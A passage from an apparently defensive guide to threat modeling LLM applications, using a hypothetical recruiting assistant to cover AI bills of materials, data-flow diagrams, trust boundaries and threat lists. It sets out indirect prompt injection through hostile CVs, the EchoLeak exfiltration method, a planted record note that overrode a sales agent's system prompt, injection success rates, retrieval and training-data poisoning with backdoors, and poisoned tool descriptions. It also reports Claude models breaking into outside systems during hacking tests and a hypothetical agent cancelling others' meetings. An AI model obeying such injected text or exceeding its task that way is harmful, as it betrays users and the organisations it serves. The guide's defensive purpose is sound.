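The model card can hold much more. The sample record in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes a text-to-speech model's word error rate (3.2%), a warning that the model performs much worse in languages other than English, and an assessment of the harm to speakers with certain accents. A comparable entry for the CV ranker could list the groups of applicants it tends to score unfairly, if the firm has tested for that.

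Parts of the model card are outdated. The field for the training approach accepts only one value from a list of five, such as "supervised" or "reinforcement-learning". But developers commonly train an LLM in several stages that use different approaches, and the G7 asks for all of them in its training element. The CycloneDX guide acknowledges that AI has advanced since the project designed the model card and promises significant improvements in future versions.

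In CycloneDX, a hosted model fits better under services, which are outside interfaces that an application calls, than under components. A team can record the service's address, whether it requires authentication, whether calls cross a trust boundary, and the classification and direction of the data. Only a model component may have a model card, so a team that wants to record both the connection and the model would need two linked entries. The team can also mark part of the inventory as complete, incomplete or unknown.

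The format can also describe a system that doesn't exist yet. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* has a "design" phase for components a team proposes or plans to use, and an "operations" phase for those already running. A team could bring a design record to the architecture review, and before deployment the board could compare it with an operations record to find any models added without its approval.

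SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, records much of the same information. Version 3.0 has one class for AI models and another for datasets, with fields for a model's type, limitations and training. An optional field records whether the system can act without human involvement, as "yes", "no" or "no assertion". An organisation can reasonably choose whichever format its existing SBOM tools support.

### Who supplies these records and who asks for them

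According to Friedman and Leiserson, several companies sell tools or services that create AI bills of materials, and at least two open-source projects do similar work. They also know of multiple major contractors that claim to keep such records internally, possibly because they expect the government to require them.

The paper reports that customers struggle to ask for useful information, and toolmakers don't know what to build, because nobody has agreed on what a record must contain. If every customer wrote its own list, vendors would have to present similar data in many different forms and might oppose the requirements altogether. This account is based on experience in the field and includes no survey of suppliers or customers.

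Friedman and Leiserson propose a starting list of 21 fields, nine for models and twelve for datasets, in addition to a full SBOM. They leave out security controls and intended uses because companies don't yet describe these consistently. This makes sense for data that computers at different companies must compare, but security controls and intended uses are two of the things architecture reviewers most want to know, so the G7 list is the better guide for architecture reviews.

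They suggest that customers should require suppliers to know what is in their own products. Their sample contract clause requires a supplier to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services in an AI system. The supplier doesn't have to hand over the inventory, but must be able to use it to answer questions. For example, a European customer might ask for assurance that the training data came from places with data protection laws. They concede that the customer has to trust the supplier's statement that the inventory exists and is good enough.

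It is also hard to know how complete the generated records are. Friedman and Leiserson give no figures, and CISA leaves measures of accuracy and completeness outside its guidance. CISA suggests using binary analysis, which examines the finished program, to look for components that an SBOM omits. This could reveal a model file inside the program, but it can't show what a provider runs on its own servers. Until somebody measures how well tools generate these records from code, reviewers should assume the output may be incomplete and ask the team what is missing.

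### What an ingredient list leaves out

Suppose the recruiting firm builds two versions of its application with the same model, database and email service. In one, a recruiter reads every draft before sending it, while in the other, the model sends emails by itself. Both versions would have the same list of components, but a hostile CV could do much more harm in the second.

The G7 elements only partly close this gap. The email service would appear among the system's components and in its data flow, and a careful team might mention the recruiter's approval under security controls. But no element specifically covers which actions the model may request, whom it may email, or which steps a person has to approve.

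Prompts are also easy to miss. The CycloneDX guide recommends recording prompt templates, but its example only names ChatML, a standard layout for marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A reviewer can't learn from that what the developers instructed the model to do. CISA allows authors to exclude files that aren't code, so they can leave the system prompt out of an SBOM and still follow the guidance.

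CISA also allows authors to include security-relevant files such as configuration files, and a team could use this to cover its prompts. If the team lists the system prompt as a file with a hash, any edit will change the hash, but someone has to produce a new record and compare it with the old one to detect the change. A manager's edit through an administration page wouldn't trigger that comparison, so the team would need to run it on a schedule.

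The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including an element for a system's level of decision making or autonomy. It recognised that this could help people assess the impact of a compromise and might become more relevant as agents spread. But the group decided against a separate element and noted that jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

That is an understandable reason to leave autonomy out of a list that seven countries must agree on, but it doesn't apply to an organisation's own review form. The organisation can add a field for the decision authority score from *AI Security Governance*. Teams using the guide's risk tiers already have this score.

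Even with these additions, a record made beforehand can't show everything an agent does. Friedman and Leiserson observe that agents may exist only for a single task, use delegated authority and call outside tools. An AI bill of materials can list a system's components, but it can't show the system's state or behaviour at a particular moment.

### Threat models in machine-readable form

Much of what an ingredient list omits belongs in the threat model, which neither CycloneDX nor SPDX could fully represent as of mid-November 2026. A CycloneDX 1.7 inventory can link to a threat model, but the threat model itself stays in a separate document or tool. The SPDX 3.0 security profile covers known vulnerabilities, not threat models. In the conference talk *Understanding the Map of Threat Modeling Through the Lens of the TM-BOM*, Narayan (2026) complained that threat models usually go out of date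 as soon as people create them and remain in the tool that produced them.

CycloneDX plans to let teams describe a system's zones, trust boundaries, data flows and design assumptions in machine-readable form in version 2.0. Teams will be able to move threat models based on STRIDE and other methods between tools, and existing SBOMs will continue to work. The release was announced for autumn 2026, with approval by Ecma International expected in December, but version 1.7 was still current in mid-November.

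For agents, version 2.0 separates declared behaviour from observed behaviour. Declared behaviour covers what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval, while observed behaviour is what the finished system does. If the declared record allows the recruiting firm's model only to draft emails, but the observed record includes emails sent without a recruiter's approval, reviewers will know that the restriction failed or somebody removed it. CycloneDX suggests that an agent could write the observed record itself, and a test suite or independent assessor could verify it. That check would be essential, because an agent that has followed an instruction hidden in a CV may also leave the unapproved email out of its record.

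## Drawing the AI component: data flows and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram can show whether text written by an applicant could pass from the recruiting firm's CV database through the LLM and end up controlling an email, but only if the team draws the parts around the model separately. A bill of materials can show only that the application contains an LLM, a CV database and an email service.

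### The parts to draw

AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends drawing the critical flows from request to response and describing what happens at each step. In the recruiting application, the recruiter's question goes to the web service and then to the code that builds the prompt. If the application also keeps notes between sessions and can read recruiters' calendars, a team that follows the question further will find the parts below. The last column labels the arrow leaving each part.

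| Part | Draw it as | What flows out of it | Who can write or influence that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV database (the retrieval store) | Data store | CVs and job descriptions | Applicants (CVs); staff (job descriptions) |
| Memory | Data store | Notes from earlier sessions | Recruiters, and applicants whose CVs the model read in those sessions |
| Prompt assembly | Process | The complete prompt | Developers and everyone else in this column |
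| Model | Process, or external entity if a provider hosts it | Answers and tool requests | Everyone who can write part of the prompt |
| Output handling | Process | Scores, draft emails, tool requests | Everyone who can write part of the prompt |
| Calendar tool | Process | Calendar entries | Anyone who can send a recruiter an invitation |
| Approval step | Process, with the recruiter as an external entity | Approved emails | Everyone who can write part of the prompt; the recruiter decides what goes out |
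| Email tool | Process | Sent emails | As for approved emails |
| Logs | Data store | Copies of prompts and answers | Everyone who can write part of the prompt |

As on the review form, the label on each arrow should name whoever wrote the data, who may not be the sender. Otherwise, a team might label the arrow from the CV database "internal" because it starts on the firm's own server, even though applicants wrote the CVs.

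Each tool needs its own element in the diagram because reading a calendar and sending an email carry very different risks. Each tool also needs an arrow back to prompt assembly, since its results become part of the next prompt. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025), a conference talk by a consultant at the security firm NCC Group, gives the example of a shopping assistant whose user asks about the weather. The weather service replies that it is sunny and adds an instruction to buy a book 100 times. If the diagram shows only the request to the weather service, reviewers won't see how that instruction reached an assistant that can make purchases.

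The type of element a team chooses to represent an AI model can change which threats they find. Many teams use STRIDE-per-element, which saves time by checking each type of element only against the categories that usually apply to it. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) drew their LLM as a process, which is checked against all six categories. They had considered drawing it as a data store but rejected this because the method would then leave out spoofing and elevation of privilege. If they had called a provider's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats.

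That last choice leaves out tampering, the category under which Nagaraja and Bahsi list prompt injection. They also found prompt injection on the flow from the user to the web application, so a team with a hosted model could still catch it by examining the flows. But it seems safer to check a hosted model against all six categories, because a hostile CV can influence a model just as easily on someone else's server.

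It is easy to draw an approval step that does not exist. Microsoft advises teams to establish where the system requires human approval and how it enforces this. If code holds each email until the recruiter approves it, the diagram should show that code as a process between output handling and the email tool. If only the system prompt requires approval, there is no such process, and the arrow should run straight to the email tool. The diagram should also show where the text the recruiter approves comes from. Brauchler warns of a model that asks a user to approve a friend request and then transfers money. To prevent this, the approval screen should show the pending action as taken from the application's code, not as described by the model.

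### Where the trust boundaries fall

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight trust boundaries in their healthcare system, with the LLM alone inside one of them. A follow-up, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), treats flows across a boundary as potential attack paths and assumes that flows within one are secure. That assumption is risky when stored text flows to a model. In the healthcare system, a data store holding users' prompts and material from outside sources is inside the same boundary as the task planner, which sends prompts to the LLM. Nagaraja and Bahsi list injected metadata among the threats to the store, but a team that looked only at boundary crossings would skip the flow from the store to the planner.

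In the recruiting application, user input crosses the usual boundary between the browser and the web service. A login identifies who sent a question but not who wrote all of it, since the recruiter may have pasted in a paragraph from an applicant's letter. Retrieved documents need a boundary between the CV database and prompt assembly, even though both run on the firm's servers. The firm could keep job descriptions in a separate store so that reviewers can see whether staff or applicants wrote the retrieved text.

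Another boundary separates the firm from the provider's network, because applicants' personal data leaves the firm at that point. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that an attacker could steal the key the application uses to call the model, or impersonate the provider using a fake address. For a downloaded model, the equivalent boundary is between the firm and the public repository that supplies the model and its updates.

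The model's output needs a trust boundary where it returns to the application, which teams may overlook if they trust the provider. Even if an encrypted connection proves that a response came from Anthropic's servers, an applicant may have influenced its wording. Tool calls cross another boundary between output handling and the tool, where the application's code should check each request against the logged-in recruiter's permissions. Brauchler recommends keeping that check out of the model's input so that nothing in a prompt can alter it.

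Logs are a boundary because they copy personal data to a place where other staff may read it, and because they preserve hostile text. If the firm later uses an LLM to summarise the logs or look for attacks, an instruction hidden in a CV reaches that second model too.

### How far to trust the model's output

The trust boundary after the model is there because an application should trust the model's output no more than the least trusted text in its input. The model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. Markers that separate the system's text from the user's don't solve this because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out, an attacker can include them in a document. The application therefore can't tell from a response whose instructions the model followed.

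Security engineers have long had a rule for data of mixed origin. As *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis* (2024) explains, they label each piece of data and usually give the result of any operation the least trusted label among its inputs. Suppose the recruiting firm rates developers' text 2, staff's text 1 and outsiders' text 0. A response based on the system prompt, a recruiter's question and a CV then gets

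trust = min(2, 1, 0) = 0

The same rule applies to confidentiality, so a response takes the label of its most confidential input. If the prompt also contains the salary the firm is willing to pay, the application should treat the response as both confidential and untrusted. It should neither show the response to an applicant nor act on it without a check.

This rule describes the worst case, not how often attacks succeed. A model might ignore 99 hostile CVs out of 100, but the author of the hundredth could still use every tool the model can call. The drawback is that distrust spreads quickly. If the model saves a note after reading a CV, that note also rates 0, and so does the response to every later prompt that includes it.

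An application can limit the spread of untrusted content by restricting what a model passes on. NCC Group recommends converting an untrusted model's output into a number or a choice from a fixed list, and checking the result with ordinary code. For example, one instance of a model could read CVs without access to any tools and return only a score from 0 to 100. A second instance could handle the recruiter's requests and receive the scores but not the CVs. The diagram should show two processes, even if both use the same model, because they have different inputs and permissions. A hostile CV could still earn an undeserved score, so the scores need scrutiny if the application automatically rejects low scorers.

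### Tracing paths through the diagram

If any text in the prompt can influence any output, reviewers can find the dangerous connections by tracing every path from text an outsider can write to an action or secret the application controls. They can do this in four steps:

1. Mark each flow that carries text an outsider can write.
2. Mark each action the application can take and each secret it can read.
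3. Follow the arrows forward from the outsiders' text. Continue through data stores, where the text may wait for months, and along every arrow that leaves a model.
4. For each path that reaches an action or secret, name the check outside the model that stops an attack. If there is none, add the path to the list of threats.

In the recruiting application, one path runs from the applicant through the CV database, prompt assembly, the model and output handling to the approval step, where a recruiter can stop a bad email. Another path carries a score from output handling back to the CV database, and no person or code checks it. If the code also lets the model choose which applicant's record to update, a hostile CV could lower a rival's score.

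Brauchler suggests a table with the sources of the model's input along one side and the destinations of its output along the other. Each cell records what an attacker who controls that source could do at that destination. The table is easier to check for gaps than a crowded data flow diagram, but the team still needs the diagram to find the sources.

To steal a secret, an attacker also needs a way to get it out of the system. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) describes an emerging technique that searches an agent system's flows for unsafe data paths. Agents are highly vulnerable when they can read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate externally. The external connection may be hard to spot. For example, if the recruiter's screen loads images from web addresses in the model's answer, the browser will contact those addresses, which could contain confidential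 text the model put there. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the browser to the internet.

Tracing gets harder when an agent can use tools repeatedly. NVIDIA notes that loops generally make it impractical to list every possible path in advance. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of six steps has a million possible sequences. Instead of listing them all, reviewers can assume that the agent may call its tools in any order, and examine what each tool exposes.

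*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an NCC Group post (nccdavid, 2024), proposes treating the model as an attacker. It recommends denying a model access to anything the organisation wouldn't give an attacker, particularly when the model handles untrusted data. Applying this rule to every model would rule out many useful applications, including one that reads confidential CVs. The rule works better as a question for reviewers, who can imagine a hostile person in the model's place and see which arrows on the diagram worry them.

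### Do LLMs need their own symbols?

Everything so far uses the ordinary elements of a data flow diagram. Shostack wants a new list of threats for LLMs but no new kind of diagram, and he considers these elements sufficient for MCP servers too. In his example, he uses them to draw an application that runs a downloaded model, and he points out that such diagrams are already common in software development.

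Others want the AI parts to be explicit. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods have no built-in way to handle problems such as poisoned memory and agents that influence each other, so teams may discover critical threats late. Its diagrams include memory stores, tool modules and channels between agents. Infosecurity Magazine regards AI as a "black box" with complex workflows, so it recommends answering "What are we working on?" with MAESTRO, a method that divides an AI system into layers.

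A single box labelled "LLM" leaves out too much. It would look the same for a model that only ranks CVs and for one that remembers earlier sessions, reads calendars and sends email. It also doesn't show where untrusted text is combined with the developers' instructions, or whether any code checks the output. A team can show all of this with ordinary processes, data stores and data flows. Memory is a data store, a tool is a process, and a channel between agents is a data flow. The problem is that the team drew too little detail, which can happen in any notation.

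Special symbols may still help by reminding people what to draw. Shostack himself mentions a student who called an LLM-generated diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries, a topic the class had discussed. Supporters of new symbols can also point out that the trust boundary was once an addition to the standard diagram. But *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) proposes another extension, for internet-connected devices. If every field adds symbols, a board that reviews all kinds of systems will have to learn them all.

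There is little evidence on whether dedicated symbols for AI components improve threat modeling. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on one company's system, which processes customers' emails and generates market reports. ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own symbols for AI components, had the broadest coverage. Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results and also rated it highest. But ThreatFinderAI was also the only method with supporting software, so its symbols may not be the reason.

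The other two methods used ordinary diagrams. One identified prompt injection in all four AI-related processes the researchers examined, and the other in none. The difference probably comes from the methods' threat lists, since both used the same kind of diagram. The researchers also found it fairly straightforward to transfer ThreatFinderAI's results to the ordinary diagram. A single case study isn't conclusive, but this one gives an organisation little reason to abandon the diagrams its reviewers already understand.

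Even Jedrzejewski and colleagues, who argue that LLM applications need a new or adapted method, draw only ordinary data flow diagrams. One compromise is to keep the basic symbols and add labels that software can check. *xDECAF* (2026) presents a tool for this, with a browser-based editor and a language for writing constraints. The recruiting firm might label CVs "written by applicants" and forbid any flow with that label from reaching the email tool without passing through the approval step. For most architecture boards, a template that lists the parts to draw and requires a writer's name on each flow would achieve much of this without new software.

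### Checking the diagram against the running system

A detailed diagram can still be wrong. Microsoft advises teams to base a threat model on how the system actually works, because design documents often simplify it. Errors in the diagram matter most at a trust boundary, because reviewers may stop tracing a path where the diagram shows that nothing can cross.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario with a hidden piece of information to find. According to Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), all four prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the boundary that staff relied on did not exist. None of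 the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

A diagram based on those prompts would have shown a closed boundary around the test network and no arrow to the internet, so reviewers could have traced every path correctly and still found none that led to an outside company. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environments Anthropic used. Neither company knew about the connection, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Anthropic also blames the models' behaviour for the attacks, but believes none would have happened if the isolation had worked.

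Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation, and wants prompts to state limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the prompt "You do not have internet access" is false and may mislead the model about where it is, while "You should not access the internet" still applies.

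The recruiting firm can test its own boundaries similarly. Its staff could try to reach an outside address from the server that runs the application, request an email while withholding approval, and compare the tools and passwords available to the model with those in the diagram. AWS recommends recording the assumptions behind a design, and the firm could note beside each boundary what enforces it, who tested it and when. Where a contractor runs part of the system, the firm should also note which company is responsible for the test. A network change could open a connection that was blocked during the review, so the firm should repeat the tests after such changes.

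## The threats a model of an LLM application should list

Tracing paths through the diagram shows where an outsider's text can reach an action or a secret. The team then has to list what could go wrong on each path, as well as some threats that no path reveals, such as a tampered model file or a false answer that a recruiter believes.

Attackers differ in what they need to control. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes five kinds of attacker: an outsider with no special access, someone who supplies content the agent reads, someone who tampers with a component, an insider, and someone who has taken over a connected service. For the recruiting firm, these could be, respectively, a visitor to its website, an applicant, the publisher of a model, a developer, and an intruder in the calendar provider's systems. The applicant is easy to overlook because applicants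 never log in to the part of the application that contains the model.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most attacks on agents succeed even if the attacker has no inside knowledge and can only send input and observe the result.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. Suppose the firm adds a chatbot that tells applicants their status, and one of them types an instruction to show everybody's scores. If the chatbot's database tool can read every record, the system prompt is the only safeguard. If the application passes the applicant's identity to the database, which returns only that person's record, the applicant can't get other people's scores even if the model follows the instruction. The threat model should therefore note any tool whose permissions exceed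 those of the person typing.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that the application reads while working for somebody else. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV doesn't need an account on the recruiter's application, and the instruction can take effect with the recruiter's permissions. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim either. Anthropic points out that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes threatens every agent that summarises it.

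In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, the retrieval step could fetch the email together with confidential documents. The instructions then led the model to put confidential text into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent that text out when it loaded the image. The employee never had to open the email or click a link, so *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes the attack as needing no user interaction. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

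Either of two design changes would have blocked the EchoLeak attack. Copilot could have kept outsiders' emails out of any prompt that contained confidential documents, or the page could have blocked images from addresses the model wrote. Neither change depends on recognising the email as hostile. VentureBeat reports that researchers demonstrated a similar attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by using a planted file to make the agent send out private data.

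### Why filters lower the rate but don't end the problem

Teams often respond to prompt injection by adding an instruction to the system prompt or by filtering the input. Neither separates instructions from data inside the prompt.

Reco, a security vendor, tested an instruction of this kind on a Salesforce sales agent running Claude Fable 5. The system prompt told the model to treat the contents of customer records as passive data, never follow instructions in them, and report any attempt. Reco planted a false internal note in one record, and the model followed it by looking up an unrelated company's deals. The system prompt covered exactly this case, though a single failure doesn't establish how often the model would fail.

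A filter is a second model or a set of rules that inspects text before the LLM acts on it. It has to identify attacks by their wording, but legitimate documents also contain instructions. For example, an applicant may ask in a cover letter that the firm reply to a different address. A filter strict enough to block attacks phrased that way also blocks the applicant's letter.

In September 2026 Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Fable 5.1 with and without its injection filters. The security company Gray Swan ran the benchmark and supplied the automated attacker for the coding and screen-control tests.

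| Test | Without injection filters | With injection filters |
|---|---|---|
| 37 mixed scenarios, attacks collected in public competitions | 0.1% of single attempts; 1.0% within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding, attacker trained on the 40 test scenarios | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Controlling a computer through its screen, attacker optimised on the 14 test scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
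| Web browsing, attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | None, with a further filter that checks the agent's actions |

In the coding test, the filters stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. For Claude Opus 5, filters cut the success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario with or without them.

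Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers seldom know the target so well and repeated attempts make detection more likely. So the 57% result is not a forecast for the recruiting firm. But if the application is a commercial product, an attacker could buy a copy and practise on it undetected.

The coding result also depends on which model answered. Anthropic's general safety classifiers diverted about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, so a team that declares only Fable 5.1 would omit the model that failed. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these may have been easier to resist because the classifiers had already diverted the requests that looked like hacking.

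Even a very low rate matters when attempts are cheap. On the mixed benchmark, the attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each hostile CV has a p = 0.07% chance of success, a thousand of them have about a 50% chance of at least one success. The rate would be lower for an applicant who copies a poor attack from the internet, and might be much higher for one who can see the application's replies and adjust.

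Other models generally did worse on the benchmark. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because Gray Swan apparently tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, which Cross reports, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injection but only 97.13% for indirect injection. The gap matters for the recruiting firm because its main threat comes from documents.

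When every attack in a test fails, the reason may be only that nobody has yet tried the right one. In February, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. The Decoder later reported that no browser attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, and suggested that browser-based injection might be solved. But in Anthropic's September tests, with the safeguards off, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 browser scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gave the model's failure rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% in July. The rate rose to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios and changed the test conditions.

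Limits outside the model don't weaken in this way. If the application has no tool for sending email, a hostile CV can't make it send one, no matter how clever the wording is or how many copies arrive. If the tool can write only to the address on the applicant's own record, a successful attack sends an unwanted message only to the attacker. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP now also holds that nobody can prevent prompt injection and that designers must therefore assume an attack will fool the model.

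These limits can fail too. Code has bugs, administrators widen permissions, and an attacker can misuse whatever the design still allows. But a team can inspect and test permissions, which it can't do for every sentence an applicant might write. Filters remain useful against harm the limits don't prevent, such as an applicant manipulating their score through text in their CV. Shahriar and colleagues found that no single defence does well on robustness, coverage, cost and scale together, and that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens.

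### Poisoned documents, training data and components

An attacker can also plant a falsehood without giving the model any instructions. Retrieval software typically converts each document and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Someone who knows what recruiters often ask can write a document that matches those questions. For example, if recruiters ask which forklift certificates the firm accepts, a person with access to the guidance folder could add a page that lists a worthless certificate as accepted. The page contains no instructions, so an injection filter has nothing to detect.

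Dehghantanha notes that a few planted documents can steer answers, and that the effect lasts as long as they stay in the index. The firm can limit the threat by letting only named staff publish guidance, keeping outsiders' documents in a separate store, and showing recruiters which document an answer came from. It also needs a way to remove a document from the index, since deleting the original file may leave a copy there.

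Poisoned training data is much harder to remove, because its effect is spread across the model's weights. The attacker might be an insider, or anyone whose text or feedback the firm collects for training. A careful attacker could plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular phrase appears. For instance, someone could add cases to the firm's records of past hiring decisions so that every CV with an odd phrase led to a job offer. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor because their CVs don't contain the phrase.

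A firm that trains its own model can require approval for changes to the training data, as it does for code, and keep earlier versions of that data to retrain from. The customer of a hosted model can do neither, so it has to rely on the provider's assurances and limit the actions that the model's answers can trigger.

Someone who publishes a tampered model or software package can harm the recruiting firm without knowing it exists. Some model file formats can run code as soon as a program loads them, so the attack may happen before anyone queries the model. The firm can choose a format that stores only numbers and open new files on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. Packages are harder to contain because their purpose is to run code. Dehghantanha gives the example of a calculator plugin that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges. Giving each plugin its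 own narrow permissions would limit the harm such a calculator could do.

Honest suppliers make mistakes as well. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 frameworks for building LLM applications, each of which let attackers run their own code. These are ordinary software faults, and the remedy is to update the framework promptly, provided that somebody has recorded which one the application uses.

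### Disclosure and unsafe output

An application can disclose personal data without being attacked. For example, a recruiter might ask what the firm pays its drivers, and the retrieval step might fetch a salary file that only the finance department may open. Dehghantanha compares this to the older flaw in which a website shows a record to anyone who enters its number. The application should check the recruiter's rights before it adds a document to the prompt. Telling the model to keep the document secret is not enough, because users can try to get the model to reveal it.

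No such check is possible with a model trained on personal data, because its weights have no permissions for individual users. The model may reproduce passages from its training data for any user. For most purposes, the firm would do better to keep applicants' details in a database and retrieve them when someone with the right to see them asks.

The prompt also contains text that the developers never meant users to see, including the system prompt and descriptions of the tools. A team should assume that a determined user will extract all of it. Passwords and access keys therefore belong in the application's code or a dedicated store, where the tools can use them without the model receiving them. A confidential rule, such as the highest salary the firm will offer, belongs there too.

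Other programs may treat the model's output as code. Dehghantanha recommends regarding an LLM as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before anything runs it. If the recruiting application inserts an answer directly into a web page, an applicant could use the model to run a script in the recruiter's browser. If the application passes the answer to a database or a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer), commands in the answer could delete a table or steal a file.

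Established remedies work well here. The web page can display the answer as plain text, and parameterised queries can stop the database from running the model's output as a command. A shell is more dangerous because it is built to run whatever it receives. The application should instead offer a short list of fixed operations, or run generated commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no confidential files and no open connection to the internet.

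False answers do harm when people act on them. The model might report that a candidate lacks a driving licence when the CV mentions one on its second page. The recruiter then rejects the candidate, and nobody learns of the mistake. Showing the relevant passage next to each claim helps, but not much when the claim is that something is missing. For requirements like a licence, the firm could ask applicants on a form and use ordinary code to check the answers.

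### Requests that run up the bill

Providers usually charge for hosted models by the token, so an attacker can run up the operator's bill by making the application do extra work. Dehghantanha calls these attacks "Denial of Cash". They include forcing very long outputs, triggering excessive retrieval and sending prompts that make an agent loop. The attacker may be any user, or the author of a document that the agent reads.

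Agents multiply the cost because they send their history to the model again at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each prompt contains 20,000 tokens, one question uses a million input tokens. The number of steps often depends on the model's output, so the developers may not know what the most expensive request would cost.

The application's code should limit the steps and tokens for each request and the spending for each user. A single budget for the whole application protects the firm's money, but an attacker who uses it up shuts every recruiter out for the rest of the budget period.

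### What an agent can do for an attacker

Prompt injection does more damage when a tool has more permission than its task requires. A developer who wants the application to read one calendar may find it easiest to grant access to the whole office's calendars, including permission to delete entries. If an applicant's CV contains instructions that the model follows, the applicant can then delete entries too. The remedy is to build narrower tools, such as "propose a time to this applicant" instead of "edit calendar", or "save a draft reply" instead of "send email".

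Narrow tools can still act on the wrong person's authority. Many applications connect to a database through a single account that can read everything, so the database applies the same permissions whether a request began with a recruiter or with a sentence in a CV. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none. Passing on the recruiter's identity solves only part of the problem. In Reco's test, an agent working for a salesperson looked up a deal unrelated to the salesperson's request, and a check on identity alone might well have allowed that. The application could also restrict each session to its task, so that an agent ranking candidates for one job can't open the files for another.

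Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. If the model reads a hostile CV and saves a note that this applicant's referees need no checking, the note may influence every later session, even after the firm has deleted the CV. Dehghantanha also describes self-replicating prompts, which reinsert themselves in new sessions. The safest design saves only what the recruiter typed or confirmed. Where that is too restrictive, each note should include its source and an expiry date, and staff need a way to find and delete every note that came from a given document.

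Tool servers are an entry point that the firm doesn't run. An agent connected through MCP reads each tool's description as part of its prompt, so whoever controls the server can insert instructions before the agent uses the tool. The operator might be dishonest, or an intruder might have taken over the server. The descriptions can also change after the review. An application can keep the approved descriptions and refuse to connect if the server's current ones differ, but a compromised server could still return hostile results. Each server should therefore receive only the data its tool needs and hold no credentials for anything else.

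When several agents divide a task, one agent's output becomes another's input. An agent that reads CVs may pass a hostile instruction to another that books travel, and the booking agent may treat it as a normal request. The booking agent should treat the message as no more trustworthy than the CV it came from, and its code should refuse anything that the recruiter who started the task wasn't allowed to request. Shahriar and colleagues found communication between agents largely understudied compared with user queries and tool responses, so teams have less evidence about which protections work.

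Many designs end with a person who approves the agent's actions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, argues that oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A supervisor may see only the final output when the error occurred in an earlier tool call. The agent may also present a confident account that encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations.

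Frequent approval requests make this worse. A recruiter who has approved 300 harmless emails this week will probably click "send" on the next one without reading it, and an attacker needs only one such approval. The firm can limit approval requests to actions that are hard to undo, and show the recipient and the attached data prominently. It could also occasionally add an obviously wrong request to the queue to test whether anyone refuses it. If nobody does, the threat model shouldn't list approval as a protection.

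### Harm without an attacker

An agent can exceed its task while trying to complete it. Suppose a recruiter asks for an interview room by Friday, every room is full, and the agent cancels another team's meeting to free one. No outsider instructed it, and it used a tool the developers had deliberately provided.

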